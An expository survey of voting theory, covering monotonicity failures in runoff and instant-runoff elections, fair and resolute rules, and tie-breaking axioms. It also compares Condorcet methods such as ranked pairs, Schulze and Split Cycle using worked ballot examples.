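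French presidential elections provide even less information, since voters name one candidate in each round. Keskin, Sanver and Tosunlu (2022), in *Monotonicity violations under plurality with a runoff*, examined the ten elections from 1965 to 2017. They first checked whether the winner could have gained enough first-round votes from rivals to change the runoff opponent without reaching 50 percent. When the winner also led the first round, this is possible if the gap between second and third place is smaller than the gap between the winner and 50 percent. Eight of the ten elections pass this test, all except 1965 and 1974, but passing only shows that the winner could have faced someone else. Keskin and colleagues then used opinion polls and political context to judge whether the new opponent might have won, which left two elections as possible monotonicity violations.

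In the first round of the 2002 French presidential election, Jacques Chirac won 19.88 percent of the vote, Jean-Marie Le Pen won 16.86 percent and Lionel Jospin won 16.18 percent. Chirac then beat Le Pen in the runoff with 82 percent. If slightly more than 0.68 percent of the voters had switched from Le Pen to Chirac in the first round, Chirac would have faced Jospin instead, and polls showed no clear leader between those two. In 2007, Nicolas Sarkozy would have had to take 7.3 points from Ségolène Royal in the first round to face François Bayrou, who led him in most runoff polls.

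Keskin and colleagues consider a change of winner more likely in 2007 than in 2002, but the size of the shift each scenario needs suggests the opposite. The 2002 scenario hardly changes the electorate, while the 2007 scenario needs more than 7 percent of voters to become Sarkozy supporters. The polls measured voters before any such shift. If those voters had preferred Bayrou to Sarkozy, their change of mind would also have cut Bayrou's lead by about 15 points. Two elections out of ten is too small a sample to give a rate, but it suggests that failures are a more serious possibility in French presidential elections than in American city elections, most of which end in the first round.

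### The defence of instant-runoff voting

Supporters of instant-runoff voting have known about the problem for decades, but most think it matters little, usually arguing that it hardly ever happens. Crispin Allard estimated in 1995 that the United Kingdom would have less than one case a century under the single transferable vote. The same year, the chief electoral officer for Northern Ireland reported that 22 years of elections had produced no evidence of it. Gallagher has since identified a case from those years, in Armagh in 1982, where the front-runner would have won a seat by losing 287 votes to a particular opponent. Allard's estimate also looks far too low. But a rate of 1 to 3 percent is still low, and a voting rule may have advantages that outweigh this flaw.

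The rates are much higher in close contests, although each study defines closeness differently.

| Data | Failures counted | All elections | Close elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 American elections | Upward | 0.7% | 7.7% of 13 |
| English constituencies, with estimated second choices | Upward or downward | 1.7% | 40.2% of 112 |
| Scottish elections for several seats | All four types | 5.8% | 30.2% of 43 |

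In the Scottish row, an election is close if, at some stage of the count, three candidates were within 5 percent of one another, and at least one of them later won a seat and one did not. Even the lowest of these rates is hard to dismiss, but all of them are imprecise because they are based on so few elections.

Miller adds that people recommend instant-runoff voting partly because it allows third candidates to compete without splitting the vote. If it succeeds, there will be more close three-way contests, and the low rates observed so far will be a poor guide to future elections. The American data show little sign of this yet, with only 13 competitive three-candidate races among 135.

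Defenders also point out that voters cannot exploit a failure they cannot foresee. In San Francisco, Engardio's supporters would have needed to know the final totals to within a few votes. McCune and Graham-Squire, who are not campaigning for the rule, agree that voters are very unlikely to exploit such failures. Doing so is easier in a small electorate. When Conservative MPs chose two finalists for their party's leadership in 2005, David Cameron had 90 votes, David Davis 57 and Liam Fox 51. Gallagher recounts a rumour that some of Cameron's supporters were switching to Fox, supposedly the weaker opponent. Seven switches would have put Fox ahead of Davis. Nobody knows whether any supporters did switch, but the MPs evidently understood the tactic.

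The third argument concerns later-no-harm, the property that adding or reordering candidates lower on a ballot never harms a candidate ranked above them. Instant-runoff voting has this property because a voter's second choice counts only after the first is eliminated. The Borda count lacks it. In the seventeen-ballot example, A wins the Borda count by 19 points to B's 18 because the two BAC voters honestly rank A second. If they rank C second instead, A drops to 17 points and their favourite, B, wins. Under instant-runoff voting, A wins either way. Fox and Bruyns found that, compared with instant-runoff voting, the Borda versions would more often have let voters in their 421 elections improve the result by ranking fewer candidates.

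This advantage is probably the best reason to accept some failures of monotonicity, but it only protects a voter's higher choices from the lower ones. In Alaska, 34,049 people ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last. Ranking Begich second did not hurt Palin, but ranking Palin first hurt Begich because it kept her ahead of him in the first count. If 2,582 of these voters had put Begich first, he would have won, and they would have had their second choice instead of their third.

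Critics reply that a failure is unfair even if nobody sees it coming. Gallagher compares it to a counting machine that randomly alters some of the votes, which nobody would accept even though nobody could exploit it. Keskin and colleagues object that a candidate cannot be sure whether winning people over will help, which undermines the point of campaigning. Failures also have identifiable losers. Begich would have won if he had talked enough Palin supporters into voting for Peltola, and Engardio lost but would have been better off without some of the votes he received. McCune and Graham-Squire respond that people can only resent this in hindsight and that few ballots are involved. Their response addresses manipulation better than it addresses fairness, since Engardio would have lost the seat whether or not anyone noticed why.

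In July 2008, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a similar complaint about the allocation of parliamentary seats, which involved no eliminations. Under the federal election law of the time, a party could lose a seat by winning more votes in one of the states, an effect known as negative vote weight. In 2005, a candidate's death delayed voting in one Dresden constituency until two weeks after the rest of the country had voted, so people there could calculate that the Christian Democrats would lose a seat if they won too many votes there. The court held that negative vote weight violated the constitutional principles of equal and direct elections, and gave parliament until mid-2011 to change the law.

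## Why a fair rule must sometimes tie, and how ties are broken

Every voting rule that treats all voters and all candidates alike, whether monotonic or not, must tie for some electorates. One example is three voters with the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB.

Suppose three voters cast the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, and an anonymous and neutral rule elects A alone. If we rename A to B, B to C and C to A, the ballot ABC becomes BCA, BCA becomes CAB, and CAB becomes ABC. By neutrality, the rule must now elect B, the old winner's new name. But the three ballots are the same as before, only cast by different voters, so by anonymity the rule must still elect A. The same argument rules out every other result except a tie among all three candidates.

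The same deadlock occurs in larger electorates when equal numbers of voters cast each of the three ballots, which is possible whenever the number of voters is divisible by three. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) introduces the problem with two voters who disagree about two candidates. That deadlock can also occur with any even number of voters, when half prefer each candidate.

### When a fair rule can always name one winner

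Seventeen voters cannot split evenly into three groups or into two, so neither deadlock can arise among them. In 1983 Hervé Moulin worked out exactly which numbers of voters, n, and candidates, m, allow a fair rule to be resolute. His result has two versions, which Xia states separately:

1. An anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists exactly when m is not a sum of divisors of n that are all greater than 1. The same divisor may appear more than once in the sum.
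2. An anonymous, neutral and resolute rule that is also Pareto efficient exists exactly when n shares no factor above 1 with m! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m). In other words, every prime factor of n must be larger than m.

An election with six voters and five candidates fails the first condition, because 5 = 3 + 2 and both 3 and 2 divide 6. We can build a deadlock by renaming A to B, B to C and C to A, and swapping D and E. This turns the ballot ABCDE into BCAED, and repeating it gives CABDE, ABCED, BCADE, CABED and then ABCDE again. If each voter casts a different one of these six ballots, the renaming gives the same six ballots but changes every candidate's name. No candidate can then win alone, for the same reason as with three ballots.

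The first condition is also sufficient. A renaming of the candidates is a symmetry of the profile if it leaves the number of voters behind every ranking unchanged. Let s be the number of symmetries, including the trivial one that renames nobody. Every nontrivial renaming changes every ranking, so the symmetries sort the rankings into groups of s, with equally many voters behind each ranking in a group. Therefore s divides n. The symmetries also sort the candidates into groups, with two candidates in the same group if some symmetry renames one as the other. By a standard theorem about symmetries, the size of each group divides s and therefore n. If m is not a sum of divisors of n greater than 1, some group must contain a single candidate, whom every symmetry leaves in place. The rule can elect that candidate, and elect the same candidate under its new name in every renamed version of the profile.

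Pareto efficiency makes this harder because the candidate whom the symmetries leave in place may be one that every voter ranks below someone else. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2018) proves that the second condition is necessary. Suppose a prime number p divides n and is no larger than m. Let every voter rank the same p candidates at the top, with each rotation of those p used by the same number of voters, and let everyone rank the other candidates below them in the same order. An efficient rule must choose one of the top p, but the rotation moves all of them. If n shares no factor with m!, no profile forces a tie, because the number of symmetries always divides both n and m! and so must be 1.

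| Candidates | No fair resolute rule if n is divisible by | No fair, resolute and efficient rule if n is divisible by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 5 | 5 or 6 | 2, 3 or 5 |
| 6 | 2 or 3 | 2, 3 or 5 |

The difference appears with two voters and three candidates. A fair resolute rule exists in this case, since 3 is not a sum of twos. But if the ballots are ABC and BAC, swapping the names of A and B leaves the profile unchanged, so neither can win alone, and the rule must elect C, whom both voters rank last.

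Such a rule must also violate monotonicity. Suppose the first voter moves C from the bottom to the top, making the ballots CAB and BAC. Swapping B and C now leaves the profile unchanged, so the rule must elect A. So C wins when both voters rank it last but loses when one ranks it first. Therefore, with two voters and three candidates, no anonymous and neutral rule can be both monotonic and resolute.

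The second condition is easy to mistake for the first, because efficiency is no longer required when a rule must rank all the candidates instead of choosing one winner. Bubboloni and Gori (2019), in *Breaking ties in collective decision making*, point out that a fair rule can then avoid ties only if n shares no factor greater than 1 with m!, whether or not the rule is efficient. This is because a symmetry always changes a ranking, even when it leaves one candidate in place.

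Since 17 is prime, seventeen voters can have a fair, efficient and resolute rule for any number of candidates up to sixteen. The usual rules still tie. Bubboloni and Gori prove that the Borda count, Copeland's rule and minimax are resolute only with two candidates and an odd number of voters. Their construction gives this profile for seventeen voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 4 | ABC |
| 2 | ACB |
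| 2 | BAC |
| 3 | BCA |
| 3 | CAB |
| 3 | CBA |

Each candidate has 17 Borda points. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by 9 to 8, so Copeland's rule and minimax also return all three. The profile has no symmetry that would force a tie. The three rules tie because they use only Borda scores or head-to-head results, which do not distinguish the candidates here.

A fair resolute rule is harder to obtain when voters may leave candidates unranked. In the 2021 Democratic primary for mayor of New York City, voters could rank up to five of the 13 candidates. Xia shows that no fair resolute rule exists for an electorate of this size. Suppose the candidates are split into a group of seven and a group of six, each voter names only one candidate, and candidates in the same group are named by equal numbers of voters. Rotating the names within each group then leaves the profile unchanged but moves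 every candidate, so a fair rule cannot choose a single winner. Such a profile is possible, however unlikely, with any electorate of 30 or more, because every number from 30 upwards is a sum of sevens and sixes.

Requiring a single winner can conflict with other conditions even when the ballots are not symmetrical. One such condition is expansion consistency, which roughly requires that a candidate who wins in each of two fields also wins when the fields are combined.

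### What a tie-breaker has to add

Each of the two standard ways to break ties violates one kind of fairness. Using a fixed order of the candidates, such as alphabetical order, violates neutrality, and letting one designated voter's ballot decide violates anonymity.

*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) analyses this choice for voting, sport and any other contest that produces standings with ties. A tie-breaker receives the standings and some further information, such as the ballots or the match results. Feys calls the requirement to treat competitors alike "anonymity", which corresponds to neutrality in voting.

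Feys's first theorem covers tie-breakers that must produce a full ranking. If some possible input stays the same when competitors are renamed so that one takes another's place, no such tie-breaker can treat all competitors alike. Suppose the renaming turns x into y and the final ranking places x above y. Because the input is unchanged, equal treatment requires the ranking to place y above whichever competitor y turns into, and so on until x ranks above itself. To avoid the contradiction, the organisers can accept the tie, favour someone by name, draw lots or obtain new information. Wimbledon chose to obtain new information after a 2010 match between John Isner and Nicolas Mahut reached 70–68 in the final set, later introducing a short playoff at 12–12.

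Feys regards the theorem as stronger than results like Moulin's because it applies whatever the number of voters and candidates. This is true only if the possible inputs include a symmetrical one. Feys uses the profile in which nobody votes to show that voting meets this condition. If exactly seventeen people vote and must rank three candidates without ties, no profile is symmetrical, so the theorem does not apply.

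The second theorem allows the tie-breaker to leave ties. Exactly one tie-breaker then satisfies the theorem's two axioms. It puts two competitors in the same group if some symmetry of the input exchanges them, and in different groups otherwise. For the ballots ABC and BAC, with all three candidates tied at the start, the groups are {A, B} and {C}. The uniqueness is unsurprising, because the axioms require the groups to be neither finer nor coarser than the symmetries imply. The grouping is more useful, because it shows when the ballots give no reason to prefer one candidate to another.

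By the third theorem, any strict tie-breaker that keeps these groups together in its ranking combines a forced grouping with an arbitrary completion. The completion orders the members within each group and also orders any groups that were tied in the original standings. "Arbitrary" here means only that the symmetries do not determine the order. With the ballots ABC and BAC, placing A above B is also arbitrary in the ordinary sense. Placing C below both is arbitrary only in the first sense, since both voters rank C last.

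### Limiting the unfairness

A committee can decide in advance which differences in treatment it will accept. Bubboloni and Gori divide the voters into subcommittees and the candidates into classes, and require equal treatment only within each subcommittee and class. If a rule meets these weaker conditions, its ties can always be broken without violating them, provided that no prime number up to the size of the largest class divides the size of every subcommittee.

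No fair rule can be resolute with six voters and three candidates, because 3 divides 6. If one of the six is the president, the subcommittees have one and five members, and no prime divides both sizes. The committee can then treat the other five members alike, treat all the candidates alike and always name one winner. Such a rule exists for any number of voters and candidates when one voter is the president. The president's ballot may count differently from the others, but the president need not decide every tie. Splitting the six voters into groups of two and four would not help, because 2 divides both sizes.

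Classes of candidates work in a similar way. Nine voters and four candidates do not meet the condition for a fair and efficient rule because 9 is divisible by 3. If two of the candidates are internal applicants for a job and two are external, the largest class has two members, so the only prime to check is 2, which does not divide 9. The committee can then treat the applicants within each pair alike. A fixed order is the extreme case, with each candidate in a separate class.

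Another approach keeps full equality as the standard and tries to violate it as rarely as possible. In *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, Xia (2020) calculates bounds on how quickly the chance of a violation falls as the electorate grows. For each voter, an imaginary adversary picks a probability distribution over rankings from a permitted set, and the voters then draw their ballots independently. The bounds hold for the worst choice the adversary can make. They require that every permitted distribution give each ranking at least some minimum positive probability, and that some mixture of these distributions make all rankings equally likely.

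When a scoring rule such as plurality or the Borda count uses a fixed order or a fixed voter to break ties, its worst-case chance of violating anonymity or neutrality is at least of order n^(−1/2) for infinitely many values of n, the number of voters. Two evenly matched candidates tie roughly this often. At that rate, having a hundred times as many voters makes a violation only about ten times rarer.

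Xia proposes a tie-breaker that uses the ballots themselves. It sets aside every ranking that has the same number of voters as another ranking, takes the most common of those left, and elects the tied candidate placed highest in it. In the seventeen-ballot example, six voters cast ABC and no other ranking has six, so ABC becomes the tie-breaking order. A therefore wins both Plurality's tie between A and B and Copeland's tie among all three. The method needs a backup only if every ranking is set aside.

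With m candidates, there are m! rankings, so a failure of this method requires at least m!/2 such equalities. Each makes the event rarer by a factor of about √n, so the chance of unfairness is at most of order n^(−m!/4). For three candidates this is n^(−3/2), and a hundred times as many voters makes the bound a thousand times smaller. For four candidates it is n^(−6), and the same increase makes the bound a trillion times smaller. Xia proves that no rule can improve on this rate when the number of candidates is even, but with three candidates the best possible rate is n^(−2).

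These rates apply when the number of candidates stays fixed and the number of voters grows large. Ten candidates have 3,628,800 possible rankings, so if a thousand voters choose among them at random, probably no two ballots will be the same. Every ranking then has at most one voter, and the method cannot work.

The tie-breaker in Xia's later paper deals with this problem by treating everyone alike at every profile where that is possible. Suppose six voters cast 2 ABC, 2 BCA, 1 ACB and 1 BAC. Plurality ties A and B with three first places each, and every ranking has the same number of ballots as some other ranking. The tie-breaker renames the candidates so that one of the most common ballots becomes ABC. It can either leave the names alone, which keeps the two ABC ballots as they are, or change B to A, C to B and A to C, which turns the two BCA ballots into ABC. A fixed convention then decides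 which of the two resulting profiles comes first, and the tied candidate with the earliest letter in that profile wins. If the convention is alphabetical order, A wins. The same person would have won if the candidates had started with different names.

For complete rankings, Xia gives an algorithm that finds this winner in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The method satisfies anonymity and neutrality, but its choice of A depends on a convention about which pattern of ballots comes first and has little to do with A's support.

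### Ties in the middle of a count

Elimination rules can produce ties before the final round, and these are harder to handle because the choice of whom to eliminate affects later transfers. Suppose ten voters cast 4 ABC, 3 BCA and 3 CBA ballots under instant-runoff voting. B and C tie for last with three first places each. If C is eliminated, the CBA ballots go to B, who beats A by 6 to 4, while if B is eliminated, the BCA ballots go to C, who beats A by the same margin.

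| Tie-breaking method | Result | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | B if the order puts B above C, otherwise C | Neutrality |
| Fixed voter | B if the voter is one of the seven who rank B above C, otherwise C | Anonymity |
| Random draw | B or C, with probability ½ each | A predictable result |
| Parallel universes | B and C tie | A single winner |

Parallel-universes tie-breaking follows every way of resolving the ties and lists everyone who could win. It treats all voters and all candidates equally, but it can leave a tie that could be broken using the ballots. Here B beats both A and C head to head, and Xia's most common ranking, ABC, also ranks B above C.

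A fixed tie-breaking order can have less obvious effects in an elimination count. If only one of the two BAC voters in the seventeen-ballot example moves A to first place, then B and C tie for last, and A wins only if C is eliminated. The order A, B, C eliminates C and elects A, while the order A, C, B eliminates B and elects C, even though both orders put A first.

Parallel-universes tie-breaking does not restore monotonicity either. In the same example, A is the only possible winner at first. When the first voter raises A, C becomes a possible winner too, and when the second voter does the same, C becomes the only one.

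Listing the possible winners also becomes difficult when there are many candidates. Wang, Sikdar and colleagues (2019) report in *Practical Algorithms for Multi-Stage Voting Rules with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* that the problem is NP-complete for instant-runoff voting. It is in NP because a claim that a candidate can win is easy to check. Given a proposed order of elimination, a program only has to confirm that each candidate was last or tied for last when it dropped out. Finding such an order is hard because a choice in one round changes the transfers and the choices available later. "Complete" means that any other problem in NP can be translated into an election of this kind, with its solutions corresponding to ways of resolving the ties. A method that was always fast would therefore solve all of those problems quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

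The totals in any round depend only on which candidates remain, not on the order in which the others dropped out. With m candidates, a search therefore examines at most 2^m sets of remaining candidates, which is 1,024 for ten candidates but more than a billion for thirty. Wang and colleagues' program follows one sequence of eliminations to the end before trying another. It abandons a sequence early if every remaining candidate is already known to be a possible winner.

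On 10,000 artificial profiles with 30 candidates and 30 voters, chosen because their ties were hard to resolve, this simple search had the shortest total running time. Adding a machine-learning model that estimates which branches contain new winners cut the time needed to find half of the winners by 25 percent, but over the complete search the extra calculation took more time than it saved. Trying random tie-breaking orders in advance did not help with instant-runoff voting, but it was very useful for ranked pairs, a rule that accepts head-to-head victories from the largest margin down and skips any that would complete a cycle. For both rules, the search was usually orders of magnitude faster than integer programming, a general method, although integer programming was much faster on a few profiles under ranked pairs.

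Political elections are usually smaller than these test cases. Among 136 election profiles with incomplete ballots in PrefLib, a public library of preference data, 76 percent had at most ten candidates. Wang and colleagues found more than one possible instant-runoff winner in 9.2 percent of the PrefLib profiles. The collection also includes rankings of films and sports results, so this figure does not estimate how often public elections depend on a tie-breaker. The search is useful even when it finds only one possible winner, because it proves that no tie-breaking decision affected the result.

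### Monotonicity when several candidates win

Once a rule can return several winners, "raising a winner never makes it lose" can mean at least three things. Suppose A is among the winners and some voters raise A:

- In the basic version, A must still be among the winners.
- A stronger version adds that no candidate who was not already winning may join them.
- Positive responsiveness, the strongest of the three, requires A to become the only winner.

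A rule can satisfy the basic version of monotonicity and still not be monotonic after ties are broken. Consider a rule that returns a shortlist of the two candidates with the most first places. Raising a shortlisted candidate on a ballot cannot remove it from the shortlist, so the rule satisfies the basic version. On the seventeen ballots, it returns A and B, with six first places each. After the two BAC voters change to ABC, it returns A and C, with eight and five. Suppose a fixed order C, A, B picks the winner from the shortlist. A wins before the change, but C wins after it, because the two voters' change in A's favor replaced B on the shortlist with C, which comes before A in the fixed order.

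A rule stays monotonic under every fixed tie-breaking order exactly when it satisfies the second version, meaning that raising a winner A never removes A from the winners and never adds anyone to them. If the rule satisfies this version and A wins the tie-break, raising A cannot add a candidate whom the order places above A, so A still wins. If raising A can add a new winner, an order that puts the newcomer first and A second makes A go from winning to losing. If raising A can remove A from the winners, any order that puts A first has the same result.

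Plurality, the Borda count, Copeland's rule and minimax all satisfy the second version. Raising A cannot worsen A's score or improve anyone else's, so a candidate who was behind A stays behind. Breaking ties by a fixed voter's ballot also preserves monotonicity with these rules, because raising A on that ballot can only improve A's position in the tie-breaking order.

Xia's method, which breaks ties using the most common ranking, can violate monotonicity where these less equal methods satisfy it. Suppose eight voters cast 3 ABC, 1 ACB, 2 BAC and 2 BCA ballots. Under plurality, A and B tie with four first places each. ABC is the most common ranking whose count no other ranking shares, so A wins. Now the two BCA voters raise A above C, which brings BAC to four ballots. A and B still tie on first places, but BAC is now the most common ranking, so B wins even though the only change was to raise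 A.

This cannot happen with the Borda count, which satisfies positive responsiveness. Moving A up one place on one ballot gives A an extra point and no other candidate any, so a tied A becomes the only winner. The Borda count therefore remains monotonic with any tie-breaker, including one that treats everyone alike.

With seventeen voters and three candidates, Xia's most common ranking always breaks the tie. If no ranking had a total of its own, the six totals would fall into groups of two or more equal numbers, and their sum would be divisible by 2 or 3. The sum is 17, so at least one ranking must have a total of its own. A committee of seventeen can therefore use the Borda count with this tie-breaker and always get a single winner, while satisfying anonymity, neutrality, Pareto efficiency and monotonicity. With eighteen members, no anonymous and neutral rule can always choose a single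 winner.

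## Rules that stay monotonic and what they give up

The Borda count, minimax and ranked pairs all elect A on the seventeen ballots, both before and after the two BAC voters raise A. Felsenthal and Nurmi consider a lack of monotonicity the most serious flaw a voting rule can have, and suggest that it may be reason enough to reject a rule. Several well-known rules avoid this flaw, but each lacks something else voters might want.

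| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of A over B | 5 | 9 |
| Margin of B over C | 7 | 7 |
| Margin of C over A | 1 | 1 |
| Borda points for A, B and C | 19, 18, 14 | 21, 16, 14 |

Under minimax, raising A increases B's margin of defeat from 5 to 9 and changes nothing else, so A still has the smallest defeat. Ranked pairs considers victories from the largest margin to the smallest. It accepts B over C, then A over B, and skips C over A because that would complete a cycle, so the ranking is A, B, C. After A is raised, it accepts A over B before B over C, but the ranking is the same.

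C's victory over A is the smallest of the three, and under all these rules the larger two outweigh it. Under instant-runoff voting, that victory decides the election once B is eliminated, because the final round compares only A and C.

### Why raising a winner is safe under these rules

Suppose A wins and some voters then raise A on their ballots. Under a scoring rule, such as plurality or the Borda count, a higher place is worth at least as many points as a lower one, so A's total cannot fall. The candidates A passes each drop one place and the others keep theirs, so no other total can rise. Therefore, no other candidate can overtake A.

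Each time a voter moves A past another candidate, A's head-to-head margin over that candidate grows by 2, and the margins between the other candidates stay the same. Under Copeland's rule, A therefore keeps all its victories and may gain more, while no other candidate's score can rise. Under minimax, A's largest defeat cannot grow, and no other candidate's largest defeat can shrink.

The Schulze method also uses margins, but it counts indirect victories. If x beats y and y beats z, there is a chain of victories from x to z. The strength of a chain is the smallest margin in it. The method ranks x above z if the strongest chain from x to z is stronger than the strongest chain from z to x, and a candidate wins if no other candidate ranks above it. On the seventeen ballots, the chain from A through B to C has strength 5, while C's direct victory over A has a margin of only 1, so A wins. A still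 wins after the change, when the chain has strength 7.

Monotonicity holds because raising A on a ballot cannot weaken A's chains to other candidates or strengthen their chains to A. A chain that starts at A never needs to return to it, so raising A can only increase the chain's first margin and doesn't change the rest. Likewise, a chain that ends at A enters it only once, so raising A can only reduce the last margin.

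For ranked pairs, suppose that no two margins are equal and that A comes first in the final ranking. The rule skips a victory of x over y only when larger victories it has already accepted form a chain from y to x. Each candidate in the chain ranks above the next in the final ranking, so A can appear only at the start. Raising A may enlarge the chain's first margin, and it may shrink the skipped victory if that was a victory over A. The chain still blocks the same victory, so the final ranking stays the same.

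*Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (Csar, Lackner and Pichler, 2018) gives an example in which ranked pairs and the Schulze method elect different candidates. The margins in the following 27-voter election have the same order as in that example.

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 10 | DABC |
| 6 | BACD |
| 5 | CADB |
| 4 | CDBA |
| 2 | BCAD |

D beats B by 11, B beats C by 9, C beats D by 7, A beats C by 5, A beats B by 3 and D beats A by 1. Ranked pairs takes these victories from the largest margin down. It accepts the first two, skips C over D, and accepts the rest, so D wins. Under the Schulze method, A has a chain of strength 5 to every other candidate. Every chain back to A ends with D's victory over A, so its strength is 1, and A wins.

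Such disagreements occur only when there is a cycle, since both rules always elect a Condorcet winner if one exists. With three candidates, both rules and minimax choose the same winner even in a cycle, as long as all the margins differ. Felsenthal and Nurmi cite a calculation that 93.75 percent of three-candidate profiles have a Condorcet winner if every division of the voters among the rankings is equally likely.

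### How the rules compare

The next table compares these rules with the elimination rules. It includes Split Cycle, a newer method based on margins. Clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other, and participation means that a voter never gets a worse result by voting than by staying home. In the participation column, a fixed order of the candidates breaks ties.

| Rule | Monotonic | Always elects a Condorcet winner | Unaffected by clones | Participation | Ties |
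|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Yes | No | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Borda | Yes | No | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | No | No | In every three-candidate cycle |
| Minimax | Yes | Yes | No | No | Rarely |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a suitable tie-breaker | No | Rarely |
| Schulze | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes, with four or more candidates |
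| Plurality with a runoff | No | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Instant-runoff voting | No | No | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Coombs | No | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Baldwin | No | Yes | No | No | Rarely |

Ties are rare under rules that compare totals or margins because a tie requires two totals or two margins to be exactly equal, which becomes less likely as the electorate grows. Ties are much more likely under Copeland's rule because it ignores the size of the margins.

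Plurality and the Borda count satisfy participation because a ballot never gives more points to a candidate whom the voter ranks lower, but they can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. With 3 ABC and 2 BCA ballots, the Borda count elects B by 7 points to 6, although most voters rank A first. No rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can satisfy participation with four or more candidates, so all five monotonic Condorcet rules in the table violate it.

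The elimination rules give up monotonicity without gaining participation. Suppose 4 voters have the ballot ABC, 5 have BCA and 8 have CAB. Instant-runoff voting eliminates A, and B beats C by 9 to 8. If two more ABC voters take part, it eliminates B instead, and C, their last choice, beats A by 13 to 6. Plurality with a runoff gives the same results.

Coombs's rule and plurality with a runoff do worst in the table, with "no" in each of the first four columns. With 3 ABC, 3 ACB, 1 BAC, 1 CAB and 5 BCA ballots, A beats both rivals by 7 to 6, but Coombs's rule eliminates A first for having the most last places. The rule fails participation with 1 ABC, 4 ACB, 6 BAC, 2 BCA, 4 CAB and 4 CBA ballots. It eliminates B, which has the most last places, and A beats C by 11 to 10. If two more voters cast ABC, C has the most last places and is eliminated instead, and B beats A by 12 to 11.

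Minimax, ranked pairs and the Schulze method differ only in the column on clones. Similar candidates are common in real elections, so this difference can justify the extra complication of ranked pairs and the Schulze method.

### Near-identical candidates

In 1934, the Democrat Charles Martin was elected governor of Oregon with 116,677 votes. Peter Zimmerman, who ran as an independent after narrowly losing the Republican primary, had 95,519, and the Republican nominee, Joe Dunne, had 86,923. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta et al., 2025) uses this election to show how two similar candidates can both lose even though together they have about 60 percent of the vote.

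In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed a precise test of how a voting rule handles clones. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. Removing one clone must not affect whether the winner comes from the group, or whether any particular outsider wins. Real candidates are rarely exact clones, but a rule that fails the test will probably also have trouble with candidates who are merely similar.

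Suppose a second candidate, A′, joins the seventeen-ballot election, is ranked next to A on every ballot, and takes three of A's six first places. Under plurality, B now wins outright with six. Under plurality with a runoff, B and C reach the second round and B wins by 12 to 5. Instant-runoff voting eliminates either A or A′ and transfers that candidate's ballots to the other, who then wins as A did before.

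Clones have the opposite effect on the Borda count. Suppose B′ joins instead, and every voter ranks it directly below B. B gains a point on all seventeen ballots, but A gains one only on the eleven that rank A above B, so B wins by 35 points to 30. A party could therefore help its candidate by also nominating a similar one whom voters like slightly less.

Using Borda scores for elimination does not remove the problem. If the seventeen ballots list three versions of A, evenly matched against one another, each has 36 points, C has 32 and B has 30. Baldwin's rule eliminated C when there was one A, but now it eliminates B. It then eliminates two of the As, and C beats the last one 9 to 8. Under Coombs's rule, clones split their last-place votes, so nominating more of them can protect an unpopular group from elimination.

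Only four rules in the table pass the test. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (2024) similarly says that the standard voting rules that pass are instant-runoff voting and certain Condorcet rules, and that the Condorcet rules are much more complicated and so harder to sell to voters and politicians. Anyone who wants both monotonicity and protection from clones therefore has to choose one of the complicated rules.

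*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lists the Pirate Party of Sweden, the Wikimedia Foundation and the Debian software project among the method's users. Ranked pairs needs more care, because it loses its resistance to clones under some ways of breaking ties between equal margins.

Passing the clone-independence test guarantees only that the right group of clones wins. Berker and colleagues give a twelve-voter example in which instant-runoff voting elects one of two clones although nine voters prefer the other. They examine a stricter condition, composition consistency, which requires a rule to choose the best group first and then the best candidate within it. Most of the clone-independent rules they study fail this condition, but one version of ranked pairs satisfies it.

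Voters and parties also have to believe that clones are harmless. Berker and colleagues suggest that doubt about this is one reason American parties still hold primaries before instant-runoff elections, even though a second candidate from the same party would not reduce the party's chance of winning. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) formalizes this concern. Instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs meet its stricter standard because they proceed in rounds, but the Schulze method, which has no natural rounds, does not.

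### When a losing newcomer changes the winner

In Burlington, the Condorcet winner, Andy Montroll, would have beaten Bob Kiss in a two-way race but lost under instant-runoff voting when Kurt Wright also ran. Instant-runoff voting is unaffected by clones, but Wright was not a clone of any other candidate, so Tideman's condition does not apply.

Binary expansion consistency requires that if x is among the winners of an election and would beat a new candidate y head to head, x remains among the winners when y joins. This is the special case of expansion consistency in which one of the two sets of candidates being combined contains only x and y. Economists originally used expansion consistency to describe a rational individual. For example, someone who would choose tea from either of two menus should also be willing to choose it when the menus are combined.

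The 27-ballot election shows how ranked pairs violates it. Without B, the other candidates form a cycle in which C beats D by 7, A beats C by 5 and D beats A by 1. A wins because its defeat is the smallest. When B joins, ranked pairs elects D, even though A beats B by 3.

The Schulze method has a problem when a different candidate, A, joins. Without A, D beats B by 11, B beats C by 9 and C beats D by 7, so D wins. When A joins, A wins instead, even though D beats A. Minimax has the same problem here, since it also elects D without A and A when all four stand.

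Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, propose a rule that avoids both results. It has two steps:

1. In each cycle, mark the victory with the smallest margin.
2. After checking every cycle, discard the marked victories. The remaining ones count as defeats, and every undefeated candidate wins.

In the 27-ballot election, C's victory over D is the smallest in the cycle of B, C and D, and D's victory over A is the smallest in both cycles that include A. Without these two victories, nobody defeats A or D, so they tie. A wins without B and remains a winner when B joins. D wins without A and remains a winner when A joins.

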